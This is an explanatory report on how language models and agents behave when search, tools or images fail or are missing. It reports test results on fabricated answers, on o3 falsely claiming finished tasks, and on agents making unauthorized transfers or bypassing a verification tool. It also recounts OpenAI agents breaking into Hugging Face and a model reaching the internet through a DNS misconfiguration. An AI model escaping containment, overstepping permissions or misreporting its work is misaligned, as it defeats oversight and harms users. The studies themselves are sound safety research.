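The same model that got 3.7% of its biographical claims wrong without search got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because earlier models found them hard, so 40% overstates the error rate in everyday use. But a request for one particular date or name is more like a SimpleQA question than a request for a biography, so a low error rate on long answers should not much reassure an analyst who needs such a fact.

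The two small models show how much abstention can reduce wrong answers. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave 2 points fewer correct answers than o4-mini and 49 points fewer wrong ones. It declined to answer about half of the questions, and a model of its size would probably have got nearly all of those wrong. The two models were trained separately, so the comparison can't show exactly how many correct answers gpt-5-thinking-mini withheld, but they can only be a small share of its abstentions unless it could have answered more questions correctly than o4-mini did.

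Even so, when gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was wrong more often than right. The larger gpt-5-thinking was right in 58% of its attempts but declined only 5% of the time. Neither is a good substitute for a search engine on questions this hard. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, users would be better off not asking the larger model such questions. For the smaller model, the threshold is about 0.85 times.

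Measuring how much accuracy a model loses when search is switched off requires its SimpleQA scores with and without search on the same questions. The 40% error rate was measured without search, and some of those errors would remain with search.

### Reasoning, obscure facts and recent facts

How much a model's performance drops without search depends on where the information needed for the answer comes from. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it except general methods, which appear many times in the model's training data. Search can supply a theorem or a worked solution, but a strong model will often solve the problem without it.

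Obscure facts are in between. They may have appeared in the training text, but whether the model can reproduce them depends on its size and training. For these facts, the loss from switching off search shrank between o3 and GPT-5, and it may shrink again with the next generation of models.

Better models can't reduce the loss on recent facts in the same way. If a port closed last week, the closure can't be in the training data of a model trained last year. The model can at best estimate from older information, for example that a port which closed in each of the last three storms has probably closed in this one, or report that it lacks current information. The average score on a mixed set of questions can therefore stay high even when the model fails all the recent ones. If 90% of the questions concern settled matters on which search makes no difference, failing every recent question lowers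 the score by at most 10 points.

Published scores "with tools" can overstate how much a model depends on search, because the tools often include a program that runs code as well as a search engine. On a reasoning test, much of the gain may come from reliable arithmetic, which engineers can preserve on an isolated network by installing the program there. To estimate how much disconnection lowers scores, testers should leave the code tool on in both conditions and switch off only the search.

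### How a fixed model ages

A language model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. Developers usually announce one date for the whole model. On an isolated network, slow installation and updates make the model's information even older.

As a model ages, it has no information about events after its training cutoff, which is like a missing input, and it gives old answers about facts that have since changed, which is like a stale input. The old answers are harder to catch because a former minister's name looks as plausible as the current minister's. A model also cannot work out today's date from its training data, so it may answer as if the cutoff were the present. An isolated network still has a clock, so it is easy to put the date in front of every question, which makes the model more cautious about things that are likely to have changed.

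A model's age is a poor guide to its accuracy unless one also knows how fast the subject changes. If a fifth of the entries in a staff directory change each year, a model that had memorized the directory perfectly would give the wrong name for 20% of the positions after one year and 36% after two. A model that had memorized a table of chemical boiling points would still be correct for almost every entry.

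A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which its answers on a subject are reliable, can be earlier than the announced one. People go on writing about an event for years, so the training data has less about the last few months before the announced cutoff. Old pages also remain online. If a company changed its chief executive a month before that cutoff, the training data may contain a thousand pages that name the old one and ten that name the new one. The gap between the effective and announced cutoffs is likely to be short for a major election, which produces a great deal of text within a day, and long for a technical standard that few people discuss. It can also differ between languages.

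An operator can measure how up to date a model's knowledge is by writing questions with known dates on each subject that matters, asking them without search, and finding the date at which accuracy starts to drop. SimpleQA is unsuitable for this because its questions were chosen to have answers that should not change, so a model could keep the same score for years while its answers about current affairs got steadily worse.

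### Does learning to search weaken recall?

Developers train models to search by rewarding correct final answers. If a search engine is always available during this training, a model gains little from recalling facts or recognizing that it can't, so it would probably do worse with search switched off. The training could also improve its performance without search, if checking claims against sources teaches the model which of its recollections tend to be wrong.

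The GPT-5 system card has mixed evidence on whether learning to rely on search makes a model less accurate without it. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, including search. Without them, 24.2% of o3's biographical claims were wrong, compared with 5.6% on the same prompts for GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering. On SimpleQA, also without search, o3 answered 54% of questions correctly and GPT-4o 44%, so o3 had not lost its store of facts. It may have done worse on biographies because it asserted more than it could support when it had room to write at length. The error rate does not show how many claims each model made, and reasoning training could have caused the unsupported claims as easily as search training.

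By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on its own knowledge, and gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 by a factor of more than five in both conditions. The approach resembles training with gaps, which in the worked example reduced accuracy somewhat when nothing was missing. No such loss is visible for GPT-5, but OpenAI changed so much else between the two models that a small one could easily be hidden.

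These comparisons are all between models that differ in many ways. A direct test would give two copies of one model the same amount of training, one with search and the other without, and then compare them with search switched off.

### What a frozen collection can restore

The GPT-5 tests allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss a local document collection can make good, though they did not include one. Assume that a model does as well as with live search on claims that the collection covers, and as badly as with no search on the rest. If c is the share of claims covered, the error rate on biographies is

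for o3: 24.2 - 18.5c
for gpt-5-thinking: 3.7 - 2.7c

If the collection covered half of the claims, o3 would still get about 15% wrong. The collection would have to cover 77% to bring that down to 10%. The newer model gets less than 4% wrong without a collection, so building one for this purpose would reduce its errors much less.

Both assumptions are probably too generous. A search of a small collection nearly always returns something, and a passage on a related subject may lead the model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have declined. On broad concepts, o4-mini made more errors with search than without, which suggests that retrieved text does not always help. The collection also has to contain the right version of each fact. In the directory example, a copy that staff replace every three months is never more than about 5% out of date, so even a modest update schedule removes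 most of the harm from ageing, provided the model follows the document when it conflicts with the model's training.

OpenAI recommends its offline web search, which uses stored pages, for stable research. It advises against the feature when a customer needs current information, a guaranteed copy of a particular page, or evidence that would satisfy an auditor. The auditing exception concerns proof more than accuracy, because a stored page may support the answer without establishing what the site showed on a given day.

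Some ChatGPT users have received cached web pages partway through an ordinary conversation. The GPT-5 card describes a security measure for connectors, which let the model read a user's email or files. After the model calls a connector, its browsing switches from live pages to cached copies. This is meant to stop a malicious web page from tricking the model into sending private text out in a web request. A user who asked for train times and then for a summary of her inbox could therefore get live pages for the first request but cached ones for any later question about trains. Few users would think to consider that the order of their questions can affect how current the answers are.

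### Training on a stored copy of the web

In 2026 the opposite mismatch also appeared, as models began to train on a frozen copy of the web and then work on the live one. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On October 23 it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it now keeps its most advanced models off the internet during training and evaluation. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company calls the replacement an "offline world", a cached version of the web in which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications.

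On September 20, a model reached the internet through an error in the settings of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training of its frontier models, strengthened the barriers, and resumed on October 1. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) restated the policy of no live internet access in frontier training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep this policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access".

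Engadget reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, writes that certain monitoring and testing processes still need outside connections. No known public comparison measures how models trained this way perform on stored and live pages. A TechCrunch article, reprinted by Ammon News as *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026), concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether the stored web works as well as the open internet.

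The question matters commercially because OpenAI sells agents, such as Dots, that browse websites and operate apps for their users. Several differences between stored and live websites could affect these agents. A stored page is the same on every visit, so training on it does not teach a model that a price may have changed since the last visit. A page missing from the store stays missing, while a live page that fails to load may work a minute later. A model that learned to give up after one failure would therefore abstain when the information was available. Pressing the order button twice has no consequences on a copy of a shop's website, but it could place two orders on the live site.

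Developers can reproduce some of this by making simulated sites change between visits, return temporary errors, or penalize a duplicate order. The difficulty is the amount of work. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted in the Ammon News reprint, wrote in September that training runs draw on many kinds of tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Each tool that used to reach a live service needs a local version, and each local version will differ from the original in ways its builders may not notice.

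A stored copy of the web has advantages for training too. As in tests on an isolated network, fixed pages make scores comparable, so a higher score reflects a better model rather than a luckier search. The answer key does not go out of date during training. The model can also make mistakes that would harm real sites or people on the live web.

This kind of training may even help customers who use offline search or an isolated network, since the model will have practiced with pages that are old, incomplete and impossible to refresh. The same test would work for both groups of customers. Testers would give one model the same tasks on stored pages and on the live web, and report the results separately for tasks whose answers have changed since the pages were stored and tasks whose answers have not. Worse results on the live web for the unchanged tasks would point to trouble with live websites,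 while worse results only for the changed tasks would suggest that the model had learned to treat every page as permanent.

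## Agents whose tools fail or return nothing

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as search engines, databases or booking systems. The model writes a request in a set format, and the software around it runs the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model reads the result and either answers or makes another request, up to a limit on the number of steps. If a tool breaks partway through a task, it is harder to know where the answer came from than when someone has switched off the model's search and knows it will answer from memory.

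When an agent calls a tool, the model sees only the text that the tool returns. It can respond to an error the tool reports, but it has to infer a silent failure from the content of the result.

### One question, three bad results

Suppose a dispatcher asks an agent whether any of tomorrow's ferry deliveries contain lithium batteries, which need special paperwork. Three of them do. The agent searches the order database for tomorrow's ferry orders in the category "lithium batteries". The table shows three ways this search could fail.

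| What the database returns | What has happened | What the agent is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| An error: the request timed out | The database is overloaded | Try again, then report that it could not check |
| Status "OK" and no orders | The database files these goods under the code UN3480 and does not recognize the category | Report that no deliveries contain lithium batteries |
| Status "OK" and two orders | The database is using last night's copy, and the third order arrived this morning | Report that two deliveries contain them |

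The error message is the easiest to handle because the agent can read what went wrong. The stale result is harder to catch, but if it has a date, the agent can compare that with the current time, and the dispatcher can look up the two orders. The empty result contains nothing to check, and the database would return the same thing if no delivery contained batteries.

The database cannot easily warn the agent, because it only compares the request with the records it holds. It has no information about whether the request used the right word or whether anyone ever entered the right record. Search engines that rank text, by contrast, return passages even when none of them contains the answer, so a failed search looks like a successful one (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026, *Search Engines Never Say No*).

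### How agents report silent failures

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how much an error message matters. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions about invented records, such as the balance of a particular bank account. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. A larger model judged an answer dishonest if it asserted a value the result did not support or gave a false reason for declining, such as a nonexistent privacy rule.

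| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|
| An error (server fault or timeout) | 0.0 |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| An empty result | 8.1 |
| A result without the necessary field | 14.0 |
| An outdated or expired result | 18.6 |
| A garbled value | 23.3 |
| A value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3 |

The overall rate of dishonest answers was 14.1%, averaged over eight kinds of failure in equal numbers. The rate would be far lower for an operator whose tools mostly time out, and higher for one whose tools mostly return old data. The two highest rates probably overstate the danger, because they include answers that only repeat the placeholder or the garbled text. A customer who reads that her balance is "#Zx!!" will know something is wrong, but she has no such clue if the balance is last month's.

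Part of the problem was an instruction in the prompt to base the answer on the value the tool returned. When Sethi and colleagues removed that instruction, dishonest answers to outdated results fell from 18.6% to 7.0%. They also examined the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents and found that none includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

Empty results led to few dishonest answers in this test, probably because of the questions. A bank account must have some balance, so "no rows" cannot be the answer. But in the dispatcher's case, "none" would be a sensible answer, so an empty result is easy to misread.

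*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle empty results from live commercial services. One service, a search engine for people and their jobs, found 28,417 people for the job level "vp" but none for "vice_president", and it reported no error. Twelve models received ordinary requests that involved such terms. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with an empty result. In 41% of those 94, the agent told the user that nothing matched, usually without a hedge, and in 12% it made up a figure. One agent that had received no results answered from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, without saying where the number came from.

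Agents tried another search term in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those attempts succeeded. They looked for people in information security under "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service files such people under "it", which is not a synonym for any of those terms.

The 41% rate covers only runs that had already gone wrong, and Li and colleagues chose search fields whose accepted terms were poorly documented, so it is not the rate for ordinary searches. They are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway carried the requests, and Monid's checks produced nearly all the clear error messages in the study. Their interest in Monid has less bearing on how the agents described empty results.

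Li and colleagues suggest that an agent should repeat an empty search without the filter. This shows whether the service is working, but not whether it applied the filter correctly, because if no matching records existed, the search would also return nothing with the filter and many results without it. Searching for a record known to exist would be a better test. The dispatcher's agent could look up an old shipment of batteries and see how the database had classified it.

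Non-empty results can be just as misleading. The people search ignored a company-size filter written with a hyphen instead of a comma and returned 160,884 people, most at companies of the wrong size. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as all of them. Neither result contains anything odd enough to make an agent check it.

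### Finding another route

When an agent learns that a tool has failed, it may be able to finish the task another way. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 questions and a library of 4,450 functions, small programs that each look up something in a database. Every question had at least two separate solutions. The test software disabled a function that the agent tried to use and told the agent to try a different one.

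Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions when everything worked and 41.1% when it had to find another way to answer. GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 38.4%. All five models in the main test lost between 36% and 45% of their original accuracy. These models are now old, and none of them reasons at length before answering, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Most failures occurred because the agent never found the right functions in the library, and this cause may be more lasting than the losses themselves. When Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, had only the three functions it needed and saw them all at the start, losing one reduced its accuracy only slightly. Developers may therefore remove much of the difficulty by telling an agent in advance which tools can replace which.

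When tests break tools at random, luck affects the score. An agent that blindly repeats its request looks robust if the fault clears, while a sensible agent fails if it doesn't. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes in advance what each task requires. In some tasks, the original tool remains usable and retrying can work. In others, one tool stays blocked and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the rest, every route stays blocked, and the agent should stop and hand the task to a person.

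Each call to an unblocked tool also had a 40% chance of failing, up to a limit, so a task with five calls had an 8% chance of running without a fault. Seven models attempted ten groups of tasks, mostly in customer service, and success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 percentage points. A model's performance with working tools was a poor guide to how well it coped with failing ones. On one set of retail tasks with working tools, MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 64.9% of the time and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 56.1%. When tools failed, MiniMax-M2.5's success rate fell to 56.1% and Qwen3-4B's to 15.8%.

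A failure rate of 40% is much higher than most operators would tolerate. At a 5% failure rate, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 53.2% of a larger set of retail tasks, compared with about 64% when nothing failed. Even occasional faults matter in a long task, because each tool call is another chance for one to occur.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen3-4B. One added recovery information to the model's instructions. It listed which tools could stand in for others, gave rules for retrying, checking and handing over, and estimated from earlier runs how often each kind of error had been recoverable. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model practiced tasks with broken tools and received a reward that was highest when it completed them. On 402 tasks that the model had not practiced, using the original set of tools, the success rate with failing tools was

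- 20.1% for the original model
- 26.4% with the training alone
- 36.9% with the recovery information alone
- 40.8% with both

The recovery information helped more than the training did and required no change to the model. Most of the benefit came from the list of substitutes and the rules. On all 1,339 retail tasks, these raised success from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the estimates alone raised it to 24.9%. This helps operators because anyone who knows the tools can write such a list. Keeping the estimates current requires knowing whether each task succeeded, which a tester knows but an operator often doesn't.

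The recovery information helped much less with silent failures. It raised success from 6.2% to 31.2% when the tool returned a server error, but only from 28.9% to 31.6% when the tool returned stale data. When the tool returned false facts, success fell from 33.8% to 29.2% with the information. An agent that has not noticed an error can make little use of advice on handling it. Adding the training raised success with false facts to 39.8%, but each model was trained only once, so a second run might give a different result.

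### When no route remains

Sometimes no substitute exists, or one exists but the agent is not allowed to use it. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for such cases. Each pair has one version in which everything works and another with a single change that means the agent should decline or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it completes the working version and abstains on the other, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

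In one of the eight kinds of change, a tool that the task needed failed. Across 17 models, the share of these pairs that an agent passed ranged from 25.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. An agent can score low because it cannot complete the task even when the tool works, or because it does not abstain when the tool fails. The first reason explains why GPT-5 passed only 62.3% of the pairs, since it abstained correctly in every pair whose working version it could complete. DeepSeek V3.2 abstained in only 31.0% of such pairs. Each kind of change had 30 to 39 pairs, so one pair changes a score by about three points, and small differences between models mean little.

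Agents did not always stop when they noticed a problem. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had received the result that revealed the problem. In a simulated bank, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Seven models canceled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

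Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed a required verification tool by using a different tool. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, although *Hell or High Water* rewards agents for finding another tool. Whether the switch is a failure depends on what the original tool was for. An agent may switch to a second source of exchange rates, but not from a tool that checks a transfer to one that moves the money unchecked. An error message does not show whether a substitute is acceptable, so the operator has to specify which tools may replace others.

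### Turning silent failures into visible ones

Agents generally handle failures better when they are told about them, so one approach is to change what the model sees without changing the model. For the services that Li and colleagues studied, this meant listing the accepted search terms in the part of the tool's description that software can check. On the worst-documented field, agents used an unrecognized term in all 88 attempts before the change and in none of 89 afterwards.

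Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction to the model's prompt. Before answering, the model had to write a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, choosing FAILED for empty, redacted or unreadable results. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, one of the frameworks, they fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. Other software can also read the line and withhold the answer. But every result was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result.

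A search engine could also report that it had found nothing reliable. Chandradevan and colleagues tested how agents react to such a report, using 557 questions and 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question once with all the passages and once after deleting every passage that could answer it. In the second case, the agent was supposed to answer "unknown".

With an ordinary search tool, three of the seven agents, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, declined to answer an average of 24% of the unanswerable questions. When the tool instead returned a message that it had found no reliable results, they declined to answer 84%, and wrong answers fell from 65% to 11%. Telling the agents at the start of the conversation not to guess without evidence raised the share they declined to only 32%.

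A message that also suggested answering "unknown" raised abstention to 93%, while abstention was only 29% with a warning placed above the usual irrelevant passages. An empty list worked nearly as well as an explanation, at 79%. These questions asked about particular facts, so "none" was not a possible answer, which may explain the apparent conflict with the people search results.

Search-R1, a small model trained to use a search engine, answered "unknown" in under 1% of cases and was wrong about 94% of the time. In 72% of the wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. Its training gave it no incentive to answer "unknown", because it was rewarded for exact matches with the right answer and never for abstaining.

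Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also answered from memory. They abstained on about 3% of the unanswerable questions after the tool's message, and on 17% when the instruction came at the start of the conversation. Their answers from memory were right for 39% of the questions and wrong for about 43%, though the scoring by exact wording counted some right answers as wrong. Memory is a reasonable fallback for facts in Wikipedia if the agent tells the user it is answering from memory, which this scoring did not check. An agent can't use memory to answer questions about new information, such as an order that arrived this morning.

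### OpenAI's training on impossible tasks

Search-R1 illustrates a general problem with training by reward. If the grader cannot tell real success from claimed success, the model gets the same reward for either. OpenAI gives this as one source of what it calls deception, which it defines as answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't.

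OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for honestly reporting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network or hardware access, or a job too large to finish. Others required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. In a third group, OpenAI removed something essential from the user's request, such as an image.

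In tests with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. In obstructed coding tasks, the rates were 17% and 47%, and gpt-5-thinking did better on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are ambiguous, rest on false premises or have no answer. gpt-5-thinking recognized 53% of the questions it should have declined to answer, and o3 recognized 44%. One explanation is that the browsing and coding tests closely resemble the training, while many AbstentionBench questions do not.

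The 61% for o3 also limits the finding that an error message prevents dishonest answers. Disabled tools and error codes are visible failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers after them. The two results come from different models and different tasks. Gemini could not have known the balance of an invented account, whereas o3 could often recall something plausible about a real subject and present it as the result of browsing. OpenAI also counts false claims about what the model did, which a test for invented values would mostly miss.

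Outside these tests, the difference was smaller. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the two models' private reasoning in a representative set of ChatGPT conversations, and it flagged deception of any kind in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In OpenAI's validation set, 81% of the flags were correct. The share of correct flags could be lower in ordinary conversations if deception is rarer there, because there would be more honest responses that could be flagged by mistake.

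The 11% figure may not apply to newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The older figures show a large drop in false claims alongside a change in rewards, but they don't isolate the effect of that change.

### The cost of giving up too early

A model that abandoned every task would have a deception rate of zero, so OpenAI's rates need to be read alongside how often the model gives up on tasks it could have finished. AgentAbstain includes paired tasks that can be used to measure this, because each pair has a version that works. Averaged over all the models and kinds of problem, agents handled 80.6% of the working versions correctly and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. Most agents still acted too readily, but they could become too quick to abstain if developers rewarded abstention heavily.

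Chen and colleagues gave no reward for stopping because they feared that the model would learn to stop too soon. Tasks with every route blocked were therefore used only in training and not scored, so the results show how well agents recover but not whether they stop when recovery is impossible.

The search experiment's best results came from a tool that refused exactly when the researchers had deleted the answer, which no real search engine can do. A practical tool has to guess, so it can also refuse when the answer is available. When a language model judged whether each passage was relevant, and the tool refused if none was, Qwen3-8B received a refusal on 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions and 28% to 34% of the answerable ones. A method based on match scores needed less computation and made far fewer false refusals, but it caught only 16% to 37% of the unanswerable questions.

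On HotpotQA, the part of the test whose questions require combining facts from more than one article, the judge raised Claude Haiku 4.5's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 40.7% to 57.3% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 54.0% to 45.3%. If one question in ten is unanswerable, the judge adds about 1.7 correct abstentions per 100 questions and loses about 7.8 correct answers. This is worthwhile only if the operator considers a wrong answer nearly five times as bad as a lost correct one, ignoring any wrong answers the judge prevents on the other 90 questions. If a third of the questions were unanswerable, the gains and losses would be about equal in number.

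Agents can also persist too long. When Wang and colleagues gave agents only functions that could not solve the task, Llama 3.3 often stopped early, but Qwen 2.5 usually continued until it ran out of steps. On solvable tasks, successful attempts took fewer steps than failed ones. A step limit based on the length of past successes would therefore save money and lose relatively few correct answers.

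To set any of these thresholds, an operator needs to know how often and in what ways real tools fail. Most of the experiments cannot provide this information because they simulate the failures. Li and colleagues point out that developers often build simulated tools from the documentation of real ones, and no documentation mentions that a service will ignore a filter without reporting it. An operator can look for such failures by regularly sending each tool a few requests with known correct answers, including some whose correct answer is "none".

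## Models asked about images they never received

A model asked about an image it never received may describe one anyway. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous but the photograph fails to upload, the model may describe a dark mole with an uneven border and suggest melanoma instead of asking for the picture again. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) calls such a description a mirage when the model gives it without any sign of doubt. The paper distinguishes mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds a false detail to its description of an image it did receive.

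Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, are prone to overlooking a missing image because they receive only the question, which reads the same with or without a picture. An agent whose tool fails, by contrast, usually gets back some text that it can examine.

### How often it happens

Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0 from 200 questions about images that were not provided, with ten questions in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to license plates and paintings. They sent the questions to models with no other instructions and used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. They counted a response that did neither as a mirage. The recent models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

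The answers were often very specific. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Comparing answers from two models would reveal that they were made up, but a user who sees only one answer can't make that comparison.

Models produced mirages more often when the prompt included a common instruction to base their statements on the visual evidence. Most then did so 90% to 100% of the time, probably because the instruction implies that there is an image. The companies' own chat apps produced mirages less often than their APIs, but the rates became similar when the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1" in the apps. A failed upload could have the same effect if the software records an attachment and then loses the file.

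In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diagnoses of disease outnumbered them in total. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers told the model that one file was attached and that it had to give a final diagnosis. The test therefore shows which conditions the model invents when told to give a diagnosis, but it is a poor guide to how many patients would receive a false diagnosis after a failed upload.

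### Why a high score without the image is not robustness

Asadi and colleagues ran four vision-language models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. A model that loses so little accuracy when an input is missing would normally count as robust.

Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept two-thirds of its score. Random guessing would give 20%, and if we subtract that from both scores, it kept just over half. Individual models also differ from the average. Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its score on the three benchmarks for which the researchers published counts of correct answers without images.

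Most of the rest must come from the wording of the questions. To test how well a model could score from wording alone, the researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written. Those patterns would not help in a hospital, where X-rays do not come with four answer options.

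Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. If 90 of 100 X-rays show no fracture, a model that always answers "no fracture" is right 90% of the time but misses all ten fractures, so it is useless for detecting them. A robust system would either label its answer as an estimate made without the image or decline to answer.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by removing it and asking a model to guess, but this probably misses some. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was gone and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On one, MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if an image were present, but they did not examine the model's internals to confirm this.

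Their alternative is to remove every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of each benchmark. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so part of that fall comes from the selection. The researchers recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

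### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer and pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The lowest average penalty for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once both are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). The difference is

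H(A | Q) - H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds once the question is known.

If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" for 90% of images, the best model that ignores the image gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its log loss (base 2) is 0.15 bits when the answer is "yes" and 3.32 bits when it is "no", an average of 0.47 bits. If the image always settles the question, a model that reads it has a loss of zero. When the answer is "yes" for 99% of images, ignoring the image adds an average of only 0.08 bits.

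Images matter much more on some benchmarks than on others. Ahmed and colleagues asked five commercial and open models the same questions with and without images. The images raised average accuracy by 77 percentage points on questions about scanned documents, but by only one point on MedXpertQA-MM. This suggests that a model gains much less from using the image on some kinds of training data than on others, although these accuracy gains don't directly measure I(A; V | Q).

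The formula is proved for the best possible models under each condition, so it does not show that training produces a model that ignores images. Enough training could in principle find even an advantage of 0.08 bits. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that training often misses it because the language part of the model is already so well trained that it accounts for most answers before the visual part has learned much.

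### Filling in the likeliest image

The second proposition proves that if every training question comes with the picture it asks about, the training penalty doesn't depend on how the model responds when the picture is missing. Two models can therefore have identical penalties even if, without the photograph, one would ask for it and the other would diagnose melanoma.

What the model does in that gap is an assumption. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

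p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model assigns to each image v, given the question q. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the result is close to the answer for that kind of image, so the model has in effect imputed the missing image.

Averaging over plausible values is often the best way to predict when an input is missing. The harm comes when the model turns that average into a single answer and describes an image it never received. A doctor could make some use of a list of possible diagnoses with their probabilities, but the model gives the user one diagnosis that appears to be based on evidence.

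The models may tilt towards disease because the images in their training data tend to show unusual cases. People publish photographs of melanomas more readily than of harmless moles. Ahmed and colleagues propose this explanation but did not check it against any company's training data. Gemini's 200 answers to each medical question were spread over several diagnoses, which fits an average over many images better than one dominant image.

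### Training a model to decline

Their remedy has two stages. The first teaches the model to tell the right image from wrong ones. For each question, the model receives five candidates: the correct image, a wrong one of the same kind, a wrong one of a different kind, and the images from two other questions. In the theoretical version, an image's score is how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer compared with a blank image. Training penalizes the model unless the correct image scores highest.

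A model that ignores images gives all five the same score, so it assigns the correct one a probability of 1/5 and its penalty is log 5, or 2.32 bits. A model that reads images can get a lower penalty whenever they carry information about the answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, in this case, no model that ignores images can be optimal once the new penalty is added to the ordinary one.

The proof does not cover the version that was used, which differs from the theoretical one. That version compares a numerical summary of the question with one of each image, never uses the answer, and adjusts only the component that converts images into a form the language model can process. In an earlier experiment, training a model on the theoretical version left mirages near their original level. One reason is that comparing images does not teach a model how to respond when none of them is valid.

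The second stage supplies that lesson. The model sees each of 3,000 training questions four times:

- with the correct image, where the target is the answer
- with a blank image, where the target is a statement that the image is blank
- with a wrong image of the same kind, such as a different chest X-ray
- with a wrong image of another kind, such as a street scene

For both wrong images, the target response is that the picture does not show what the question asks about. This resembles training with missing inputs, except that the model learns to decline to answer rather than to answer as well as it can without the input.

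### How well the training worked

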